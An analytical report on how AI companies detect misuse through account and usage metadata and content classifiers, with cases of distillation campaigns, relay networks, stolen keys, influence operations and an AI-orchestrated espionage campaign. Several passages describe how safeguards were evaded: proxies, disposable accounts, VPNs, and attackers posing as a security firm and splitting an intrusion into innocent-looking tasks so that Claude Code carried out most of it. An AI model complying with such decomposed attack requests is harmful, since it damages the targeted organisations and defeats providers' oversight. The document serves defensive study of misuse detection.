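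| Asking for help with a terrorist attack | Terrorism | 5 | 1 | Low |
| Asking about methods of self-harm | Self-harm | 1 | 0 | Very low |

Bot detection is the closest comparison to detecting AI misuse, because both involve many accounts or a lot of automated activity. But an AI provider still has to separate abusive programs from the legitimate ones its API exists to serve. Spam is a weaker comparison, because a spammer on a messaging service has to send every message through it, while one who uses an AI model can ask for a single template and send it a million times elsewhere.

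Phishing has the same problem. A messaging service can notice an account that sends one link to hundreds of strangers, but the AI provider may see only a short request for a web page. Metadata may or may not help an AI provider detect influence campaigns. Kamara and colleagues note that efforts to find coordinated fake accounts on social media have relied mainly on metadata, but one account with an AI provider can write the posts for all of those fake accounts.

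Hash matching recognises only copies of images that investigators already know about, so it can't detect newly generated abuse imagery. An AI provider therefore can't expect scanning to work as well as it did for Pfefferkorn's respondents, but nothing in the survey suggests that metadata would detect what scanning misses.

For harassment and self-harm, respondents mostly relied on user reports, which metadata is unlikely to replace. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide late at night may have the same usage record as someone who can't sleep and is asking about films.

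## The account and usage signals AI companies act on today

Some of the services in Pfefferkorn's survey used metadata to choose what staff should review. AI companies now use it in much the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all publish some description of how they look for misuse. In most of the procedures they describe, software first scans prompts and outputs, and metadata then helps decide which accounts to examine or restrict.

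The companies collect far more signals than they say they act on. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the user's device, operating system, internet provider, time zone, IP address and times of access. It also lists "probabilistic identifiers", which are usually guesses, based on similarities between two devices, that both belong to the same person. Anthropic said it processed personal data partly to detect misuse and fraud, but did not link any of these signals to a particular action.

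The table covers signals and measures whose use a company has described, or has acknowledged after outsiders found it.

| Signal or measure | Company | What it can show | What the company does | Is content also used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each end user of an app | OpenAI | Who sent a flagged request | Delays answers or blocks that user | Yes, a classifier raises the flag |
| Frequency and severity of content flags | Microsoft | Whether harmful requests recur | Reviews a sample, may slow or suspend access | Yes |
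| "Usage patterns" | Google | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, Google also processes the text |
| Country of the phone number | Anthropic | Whether the user is likely to be in a supported country | Refuses login | No |
| Time zone and proxy address | Anthropic, since withdrawn | Possible use from China or through a relay | Not stated | Not to make the check |
| Identity document and selfie | Anthropic | Who the user is | Allows access, but a ban can follow | Possibly, through past violations |
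| Approval for sensitive security work | OpenAI | Who has permission | Opens access to specialised models | Yes, monitoring continues |
| Account age, hours of activity, usage over time, stated age | OpenAI | Whether the user is probably under 18 | Adds protections for teenagers | Yes, general topics |

### What happens first at Google

According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, automated safety classifiers first look for abuse. If they detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may start logging the customer's prompts, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones. Google may then ask the customer for an explanation. It can suspend customers who don't fix the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

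The first step in Google Cloud's abuse monitoring seems to depend on content. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* explained how its classifiers work by referring readers to the instructions for its safety filters, which check the text itself. Google probably uses metadata in the second step, when it decides whose activity to investigate, but it doesn't explain how it makes that decision for cloud customers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* for the Gemini API, a separate service for developers, is a little more specific: staff may review a project if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". This implies that Google tracks activity over time, but it may well be counting content flags.

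The second step depends partly on the customer's contract, a piece of account data unrelated to suspicion. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. If two companies send identical prompts and trigger the same classifier, Google might log only one company's prompts.

For some of the most capable models, Google logs content without waiting for a suspicious pattern. It normally logs every prompt and response when customers use Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or GPT Astra through Google Cloud, and automated tools then search the log. Google could still use suspicious patterns to decide which logs to examine first.

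Google may log prompts and responses from a version of Gemini 4 Argon that has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, turn them into "anonymized shingles" and analyse usage patterns. Shingles are normally short, overlapping strings of text. Two documents that share many of them are near copies, so Google could use shingles to detect several accounts working from the same script. That purpose is an inference, because Google doesn't explain what it compares the shingles with or what it means by usage patterns.

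### Counting flags at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes the next stage, in which a company turns many separate flags into a judgement about one customer. For the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on Azure, classifiers label harmful text and images and rate their severity. A second system, "abuse pattern capture", then scores the customer by how often the labels appear, how severe they are and whether the trend is getting worse. It also looks for signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

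A novelist who triggers the violence classifier once a week would presumably get a much lower score than a customer who triggers it forty times a day, with more severe requests each day. The pattern adds information, but every item in it is a derived signal, so the system would have nothing to count if the classifiers stopped reading the text.

When its system finds signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. An AI model normally does the first review, and staff may step in if the model's confidence is too low. Microsoft allows some customers to opt out of human review. If software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse in their traffic, Microsoft may ask them to turn human review back on to reduce their risk of losing access.

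Amazon's documentation has even less about metadata. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers Bedrock, the service where Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several companies, and names no account or usage signals. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it generally keeps all traffic. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer with questions, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. AWS very probably uses login and billing data against stolen accounts, as cloud companies generally do, but it doesn't mention this as part of Bedrock's abuse detection.

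### Safety identifiers: one user among thousands

Suppose a homework app sends questions from 50,000 students to OpenAI through the developer's one account. In one week, a classifier flags twenty questions about dangerous pathogens. The account record would look the same whether they came from twenty curious students or from one person who kept trying.

OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can tell these cases apart. The identifier is a string of characters that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* recommends hashing the person's username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original, though a hash doesn't hide an address from someone who can guess it. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead.

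OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process, introduced with GPT-5, in which a classifier, rather than the identifier itself, first sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

Identifiers let OpenAI act against one person. It may first delay that person's answer while it runs more checks, then deliver the answer or stop the request. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models. OpenAI says it may currently do this over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It also says it cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block could be hard to undo.

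OpenAI applies similar rules to hacking. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the developer hasn't supplied identifiers for individual users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If the developer has supplied them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Identifiers are optional, but developers with many users have a strong reason to send them.

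OpenAI relies on developers to assign user identifiers honestly and keep them stable. It asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts in their apps, a switch OpenAI may not be able to see. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs. A developer who sends one with text requests has to send it again with image requests, or OpenAI may not connect the two.

Other companies use similar identifiers. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to several AI companies. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how developers can use the gateway to tell OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta which end user a request belongs to. Microsoft gives its Azure customers a list of their own "potentially abusive users". It compiles the list from the content of customers' requests and the user information sent with them.

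### Limits as a safeguard and as a penalty

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time, and a spending limit caps its bill. A limit that applies to everyone forces a large operation to open more accounts, but it doesn't detect misuse. A spending limit also caps how much a thief can charge to a stolen key.

Companies also lower limits as a penalty. For the Gemini API, Google lists temporary usage limits among the steps it may take against customers who break its rules, along with emails, suspension and, as a last resort, account closure. Microsoft can slow a customer's access after its software detects abuse. Content classifiers usually prompt these limits. Neither company describes reaching an ordinary limit as a sign of misuse, which makes sense because successful customers often do so.

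### Where the customer is

Location is one of the few areas where metadata alone can show a violation. Anthropic does not allow people in China and some other countries to use its models, whatever they ask. In 2025, Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* said that users of its chat service had to be physically in a supported location and needed a phone number from one to log in.

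A phone number is fairly weak evidence of where someone is. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that many Chinese developers reach Claude with foreign phone numbers and credit cards. A phone number also doesn't show who owns a company. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's ban to firms more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever those firms operate. A subsidiary in Singapore may have a local address, bank card and network, so its usage record would not reveal a Chinese parent.

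The Decoder reports that a Reddit user found an undocumented check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, dating from a version released in April 2026. If a user connected through a proxy (an intermediate server), the software checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese website or AI laboratory.

Claude Code sent the result back to Anthropic in the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with each request, by changing the date format and replacing an apostrophe with a nearly identical one. A time zone is metadata, but here it was sent within the content, so Anthropic had to look at a line of the prompt to recover it.

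An Anthropic employee called the feature an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, and said stronger measures had since replaced it. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported on 1 July that the company was removing the feature. Neither article describes what Anthropic did with the accounts it flagged. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which relays another newspaper's report, also mentions that Anthropic monitors time zones. That may refer to the same code or to a separate check.

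The episode shows that companies use some signals they don't publish. Secrecy makes these signals harder to evade, because a customer who knows about a time-zone check can change the time zone. But it also prevents honest customers from knowing why they came under suspicion. Someone who moved from Shanghai to London and never changed the time zone on their laptop might have looked like a customer in China.

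### Who the customer is

Identity checks give a provider information it can't get from usage. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. The registration number could help Anthropic look up a company's owners, although Anthropic doesn't say it does this.

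Anthropic is vague about what prompts an identity check. It says users may see a request when they access certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* also criticised a revised consumer privacy policy for not explaining when checks would happen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that checks can follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale.

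Identity verification confirms that a person matches a document. It should make bulk accounts much more expensive, since someone who wants 1,000 verified accounts needs a supply of documents and faces as well as email addresses. It doesn't show what the person intends to do, so someone who verifies with a valid passport can still ask for malware.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee access either. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram from users who said Anthropic blocked them after they verified with Russian documents. EconoTimes found that some users with Chinese passports lost access and others kept it, so the passport may not decide the outcome by itself. Anthropic says it can ban users for repeated violations of its rules, which could include violations its software found by reading content.

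A check at one company can also lead customers to switch to another. The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had the same prohibition on certain countries but did not require identity documents. The co-founder of a start-up in Beijing lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced its policy, though he didn't know whether the policy was the cause. He switched to OpenAI's competing product.

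After a violation, OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones, according to a company post reproduced in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*. It probably links accounts through shared phone numbers, payment details or devices, but the post doesn't describe the method.

### Permission in advance

Penetration testers and attackers often look the same in metadata, so companies with trusted-access programmes ask users about permission before the work starts. OpenAI, for example, reviews applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme before giving them access to models for security work.

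Approval at one level, called Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service working in a particular organisation and project with a particular model. The next level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates in its highest risk category for hacking, customers must also list the IP addresses they will use. A request from any other address should then fail, so OpenAI could use metadata alone to block a thief with a stolen key.

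OpenAI still uses software to monitor these models for suspicious activity, and warns that the software may occasionally flag legitimate security work. Approval therefore gives the content classifiers context they would otherwise lack about whether a request to break into a server was authorised.

Joining such a programme can lead to more monitoring. Google Cloud hosts several Claude models that it normally exempts from its rule of logging everything. Anthropic's own Cyber Verification Program gives customers more freedom in what they may ask these models. When customers turn on the models' advanced features under that programme, Google Cloud applies the logging rule and so keeps a fuller record of their requests.

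### Age prediction in ChatGPT

The closest large example of behavioural classification at an AI company estimates users' ages rather than detecting misuse. In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing a system on ChatGPT's consumer plans that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age.

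All four signals are metadata, but the system also uses content. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the "general topics you talk about". OpenAI presents both lists as examples, so the system may have used topics from the start. Either way, it isn't a test of metadata alone.

If the system flags an adult as possibly under 18, it moves the account to a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. This version reduces graphic violence, avoids sexual, romantic or violent role play, limits some other material and shows no adverts. OpenAI emails the user, who can prove their age through Persona with a live selfie or an identity document. Users in Italy may need both. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age.

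OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. This means wrongly treating more adults as teenagers in order to miss fewer teenagers. That's reasonable when most of those adults only have to take a selfie and put up with some annoyance, but it would be much harder to defend if the system closed their accounts.

Age prediction also has a much higher base rate than misuse detection, which makes its flags more reliable. Suppose 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, and the system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so two thirds of its flags would be right. With the same error rates and only 100 misusing accounts in a million, it would flag 90 of them and about 50,000 honest customers, so fewer than one flag in 500 would be right.

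OpenAI can also check some of its age predictions. When an adult flagged as a minor sends a selfie or identity document, OpenAI learns that the prediction was wrong and can use that to improve the system. It learns less about minors it mistakes for adults, because they have little reason to correct it. Misuse detection has no similar check, because no document shows that a customer isn't planning a fraud.

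### What the companies publish about accuracy

None of these five companies seems to publish a recall, false-positive rate or precision for any of the account or usage signals described here. OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect", and it expects its cybersecurity checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic". Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse may be less accurate when nobody reviews the content, but doesn't say by how much. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had not released figures by 12 November 2026 for how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed.

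Anthropic has reported a fall in the amount of data that distillers collect. This is the closest thing to a measure of how well these signals work, but the fall reflects several defences together, including some that read content.

OpenAI could probably publish a useful minimum for the system's false positives with little effort, by counting the adults who proved their age after the system moved them to the teenage version. The true number would be higher, because some adults won't bother to verify and others may not want to send a company an image of their face.

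## Reported cases: what metadata revealed and what it did not

AI companies publish almost no error rates for their account and usage signals, but they describe some of the operations they have caught. Investigating an operation involves discovery (noticing that something is wrong), linking (working out which accounts belong together) and attribution (identifying who is behind them). Metadata can be enough for one of these tasks and no help with another.

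### Three companies and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the companies used relays to get around its ban on access from China.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence from metadata | Evidence from content |
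|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to particular researchers | Requests for step-by-step reasoning, grading tasks, censorship-safe versions of political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Coding, data analysis and tool use, and later attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
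| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans | Coding and tool use |

In its February account, Anthropic says that the prompts in these campaigns differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. Volume is metadata, but software has to read prompts to judge their structure and focus. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and it became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The account therefore doesn't show that metadata alone would have found the campaigns.

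Metadata played a larger part in linking accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, the kind of pattern that Facebook's SynchroTrap is designed to detect. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which a program spreads requests across many accounts to increase throughput and avoid detection. Moonshot's activity was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account and several ways of accessing the model.

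Attribution seems to have rested mostly on metadata. Anthropic lists matching IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It doesn't explain what it means by "request metadata". An email address or user ID attached by the client software would be metadata, but a researcher's name in a file path inside a prompt would be content, even if Anthropic counted it as request metadata.

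One behavioural signal in the MiniMax case was visible without reading any content. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest developers also try new models on release day, but thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together.

### Why the group stood out

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be 22 exchanges a day, which a programmer using a coding assistant could reach in a morning. A volume limit low enough to flag such an account would also flag many ordinary customers.

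Suppose 300 accounts have 670 exchanges each, share six payment cards between them, and start and stop together. They look like one customer who opened 300 accounts to send about 200,000 exchanges. An investigator would want to know why. The reason might be innocent, but the investigator would have no reason to ask about any of the accounts alone.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the mean. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each. Some of the other accounts may have handled more traffic than was counted. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and the 16 million total presumably excludes those requests.

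### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. In a letter, Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in the letter that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

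In September Anthropic reported that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Where it gives both the number of accounts and the dates, readers can calculate the average activity per account. These averages are approximate because several of the figures are minimums or rounded.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Mean per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
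| Alibaba, from the June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |

An account making 860 exchanges a day might attract attention by itself, at least if it were new, but one making six a day would not. The Moonshot case would also have been difficult to spot from the text of the requests. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own Kimi model, but the company forwarded their requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. The prompts were therefore real people's questions, as varied as any others. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where the forwarded requests would look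 like local use.

Alibaba's campaign, by contrast, disguised its metadata better than its prompts. It added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and software that reads prompts can easily match a repeated instruction. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home connections. Each of these removes something a provider could use to link accounts. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

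The campaign continued after it was discovered. The September report counts over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of them came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day.

Anthropic now says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to relay networks. It then tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It uses classifiers trained to recognise extraction to decide which requests to block. By this description, Anthropic detects fraudulent access mostly from metadata and uses content to learn what the access was for.

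In some cases of distillation, the distiller has no suspicious account for the provider to find. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which got them from apps and relays that had logged their users' conversations. Anthropic might detect such a relay, but the requests came from people who wanted the answers.

### Replies and criticism

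None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered the June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). There is therefore no competing explanation of what the accounts were doing, though the companies' silence isn't an admission.

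Critics have mostly disputed whether distillation is wrong. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate technique that laboratories routinely use on their own models. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. These objections concern how to judge the campaigns and don't offer another explanation for thousands of accounts with false identities.

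The better objection is that outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic's February announcement contains no IP addresses, payment records or samples of the request metadata. Readers have to trust that the matches with staff profiles were close and that nobody had planted the matching details.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since backed the general accusation in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international brand of Zhipu, and say the companies also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies, so the advisory may not be strong independent support. It also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

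The agencies recommend three signals that don't require reading prompts. Providers should compare what an account uses with what its subscription costs, because Chinese developers had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams. Providers should also look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for accounts with as much traffic as a large business. A legitimate start-up with a deadline could trigger the last two signals on its first day.

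### A stolen key that worked for three weeks

When an API key is stolen, the account it belongs to is genuine and may have years of good history. That history helps the provider, who can compare the key's current use with that customer's past behaviour instead of an average customer's.

Suppose a small firm usually sends about 500 requests a day to a cheap model, during office hours and from one cloud network. One night, its API key sends 5,000 requests to the most expensive model from a network in another country. A new office abroad, a deadline or a software upgrade could each explain one of these changes, but all three are much less likely to coincide on the same night. The provider could suspend the key or call the firm without reading any prompts.

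This works less well for large customers. A thief who sends 500 requests a day doubles the small firm's traffic but adds only 0.1% to a key that normally sends 500,000. That is far less than the normal variation in a large customer's traffic. A change of location helps only if the real owner works from a few predictable places. A large customer may also already use every model the provider sells, so the thief's choice of model may not stand out.

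Anthropic's September report describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who took AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and compromised a French retail chain. Nobody shut the key down in that time, whatever had changed in its usage record. A log of token counts would not have identified the retailer. Identifying it required content or other evidence of the break-in.

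A provider can also make stolen keys less useful by replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire after a short time. A thief who copies one of these tokens soon has to steal another. Okta, a login and identity company, recommends this approach and sells software that issues the tokens, but the reasoning applies whichever software a provider uses.

### Many customers behind one account

Okta investigated relays in 2026 and found more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms. One of them, Poison Claude, openly explains that it collects accounts that come with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers, and sends each buyer's request through one of those accounts. It charges 5–15% of the official price, so it earns $5 to $15 from each $100 of credit and loses money if an account with that much credit costs more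 than that to obtain.

The operators had left a status page open to anyone, and it showed 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service, Ecomagent, had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta learned this from advertisements and configuration mistakes, not from the patterns of use that an AI provider would see.

When users go through a relay, the provider can no longer treat each account as one person. Suppose 872 users send 20 requests each on a given day and the relay spreads them over 100 accounts. Each account handles about 174 requests, in a mix of languages, tasks and times of day. One user's 20 requests may go through 20 different accounts. The provider can build a detailed behavioural profile of every account without learning how any individual user behaves.

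Mixed usage may reveal the relay, since few individuals write code overnight, translate contracts in the morning and use every available model. But a legitimate app with many users produces a similar mixture. Evidence from sign-up is often clearer. Okta examined an AI video service that offered free trials and counted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 IP addresses, or about 420 per address. Many sign-ups used disposable email domains, but the most common domain was qq.com, a popular Chinese service that also has many honest users. Okta warns that blocking by IP address is risky too, because attackers using residential proxies may appear to connect from an ordinary household's address.

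The relay also controls what reaches the provider. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent the same questions to each relay and to the official service and compared the answers. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Some relays may have substituted a cheaper model, but changing the instructions or reusing stored answers could have had the same effect.

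Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relays had added hidden text or just inflated the count. If a relay did add 60,000 tokens of its own instructions to a one-line question, the provider's record would reflect the relay's software much more than the customer. If a relay answers from a stored copy or another company's model, the provider has no record of the request.

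The study measured what customers received, not what providers could detect. Its sample also leaves out relays that take only cryptocurrency or have no English interface, which are probably more like the relays in Anthropic's cases.

### What the relays were hiding

Metadata alone gives good grounds for banning one relay described in Anthropic's September report. Someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Within days, more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through the relay.

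One of those customers spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Nothing in the account record could have distinguished that hour from the other customers' work. Anthropic had to look at the content to find it, and even its classifiers had not blocked the request, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

Another case began in May 2026, when a content classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through US infrastructure and, according to Anthropic, used a zero data retention service to hide what its users were asking.

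The platform's developers made this easier to uncover by using Claude for their own programming outside that service, through grey-market resellers and fake accounts. There, they openly mentioned academic customers who ran into Claude's safety classifiers. Without those conversations, the investigators would have had much less evidence of what the relay was for. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

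Reading a conversation can also fail to reveal misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play with an AI companion, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange. But most of the studio's accounts belonged to relay networks, and Anthropic says that its broader measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts. Metadata could therefore justify action even though the text of a conversation could not, but it showed illicit access rather than a dating scam.

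Anthropic banned researchers in two cases involving venoms, toxins and viral proteins. The content had raised the concern, but Anthropic's stated reason for the bans was that the users had evaded its regional restrictions, which broke its rules regardless of the content.

### Espionage at several requests a second

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) emphasises how fast and heavily the attackers used Claude Code. The group, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state, used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the rest, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data.

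Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote, so it seemed to be analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

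These are good reasons to think that a program was in charge, but not that it was attacking anyone. A company running a dozen coding agents could reach several requests a second. OpenAI's sample usage record, which probably came from a program that sorted documents, has 14 input tokens for every output token. Anthropic's blog post of the same title (2025) first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, which would have been far more unusual, but Anthropic corrected it the next day.

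Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. That could mean sustained volume or a long run of requests that classifiers found suspicious. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences, and had split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A system that added up many weak signs would have had an advantage over one that judged each request separately, whether the signs came from volume or from classifiers. After the attack, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began to develop early detection for autonomous attacks.

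Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, but it doesn't explain how it linked the accounts or give the evidence for its "high confidence" that a state sponsored the group. The speed of the requests can't show state sponsorship, since a criminal gang with the same software would send them just as quickly.

### Influence operations that looked like office work

The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) did not need such speed. One, from Iran, used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). An ordinary freelance writer could use ChatGPT for that many articles in a few months.

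The other was a Russian operation that ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. VPN use might justify a closer look at an account, but many people use VPNs for work or privacy.

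The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create material for the campaign itself. The reports described the think tank and how the operators apparently controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the reports gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. That part of the attribution rested on content, because in metadata such a report looks like a few hundred words of ordinary office writing.

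*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees wrote much of the think tank's published material themselves, as original research, and seem not to have known about the Russian connection. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The amount of usage on record would have been a poor guide to the operation's effect.

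Other OpenAI cases also depended on what people wrote. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote criticism of the United States. Their operators had ChatGPT polish work reports that discussed how they kept the operation secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated posts on social media and led to a group of accounts that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel. Someone outside the service could have noticed those posts, so a provider can discover an operation this way without scanning its customers' prompts, though it would still need to confirm which accounts had written the posts.

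### Cases that companies chose to publish

Anthropic says that the operations in its September report are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, rather than typical cases. Such a collection can show that a signal has worked at least once but not how often it works, because undetected operations go unreported and companies seldom publish cases in which they investigated an honest customer.

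Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and fewer than half had notable potential for harm, even though Anthropic had particular reason to distrust these users. A provider that treated the association itself as proof of dangerous research would have been wrong most of the time.

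The companies also have a stake in how these cases are interpreted. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses. In February it argued that their apparent progress depended significantly on American models, and that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it already supported. The June letter to lawmakers, as Lawfare summarises it, warned of help to China's military and a huge subsidy to Chinese companies. In September Anthropic used the biology cases to argue for keeping customers' data and checking their identities. These interests are a reason to want the underlying records. They do not make the accusations false, and the corroboration from other companies supports the accusations.

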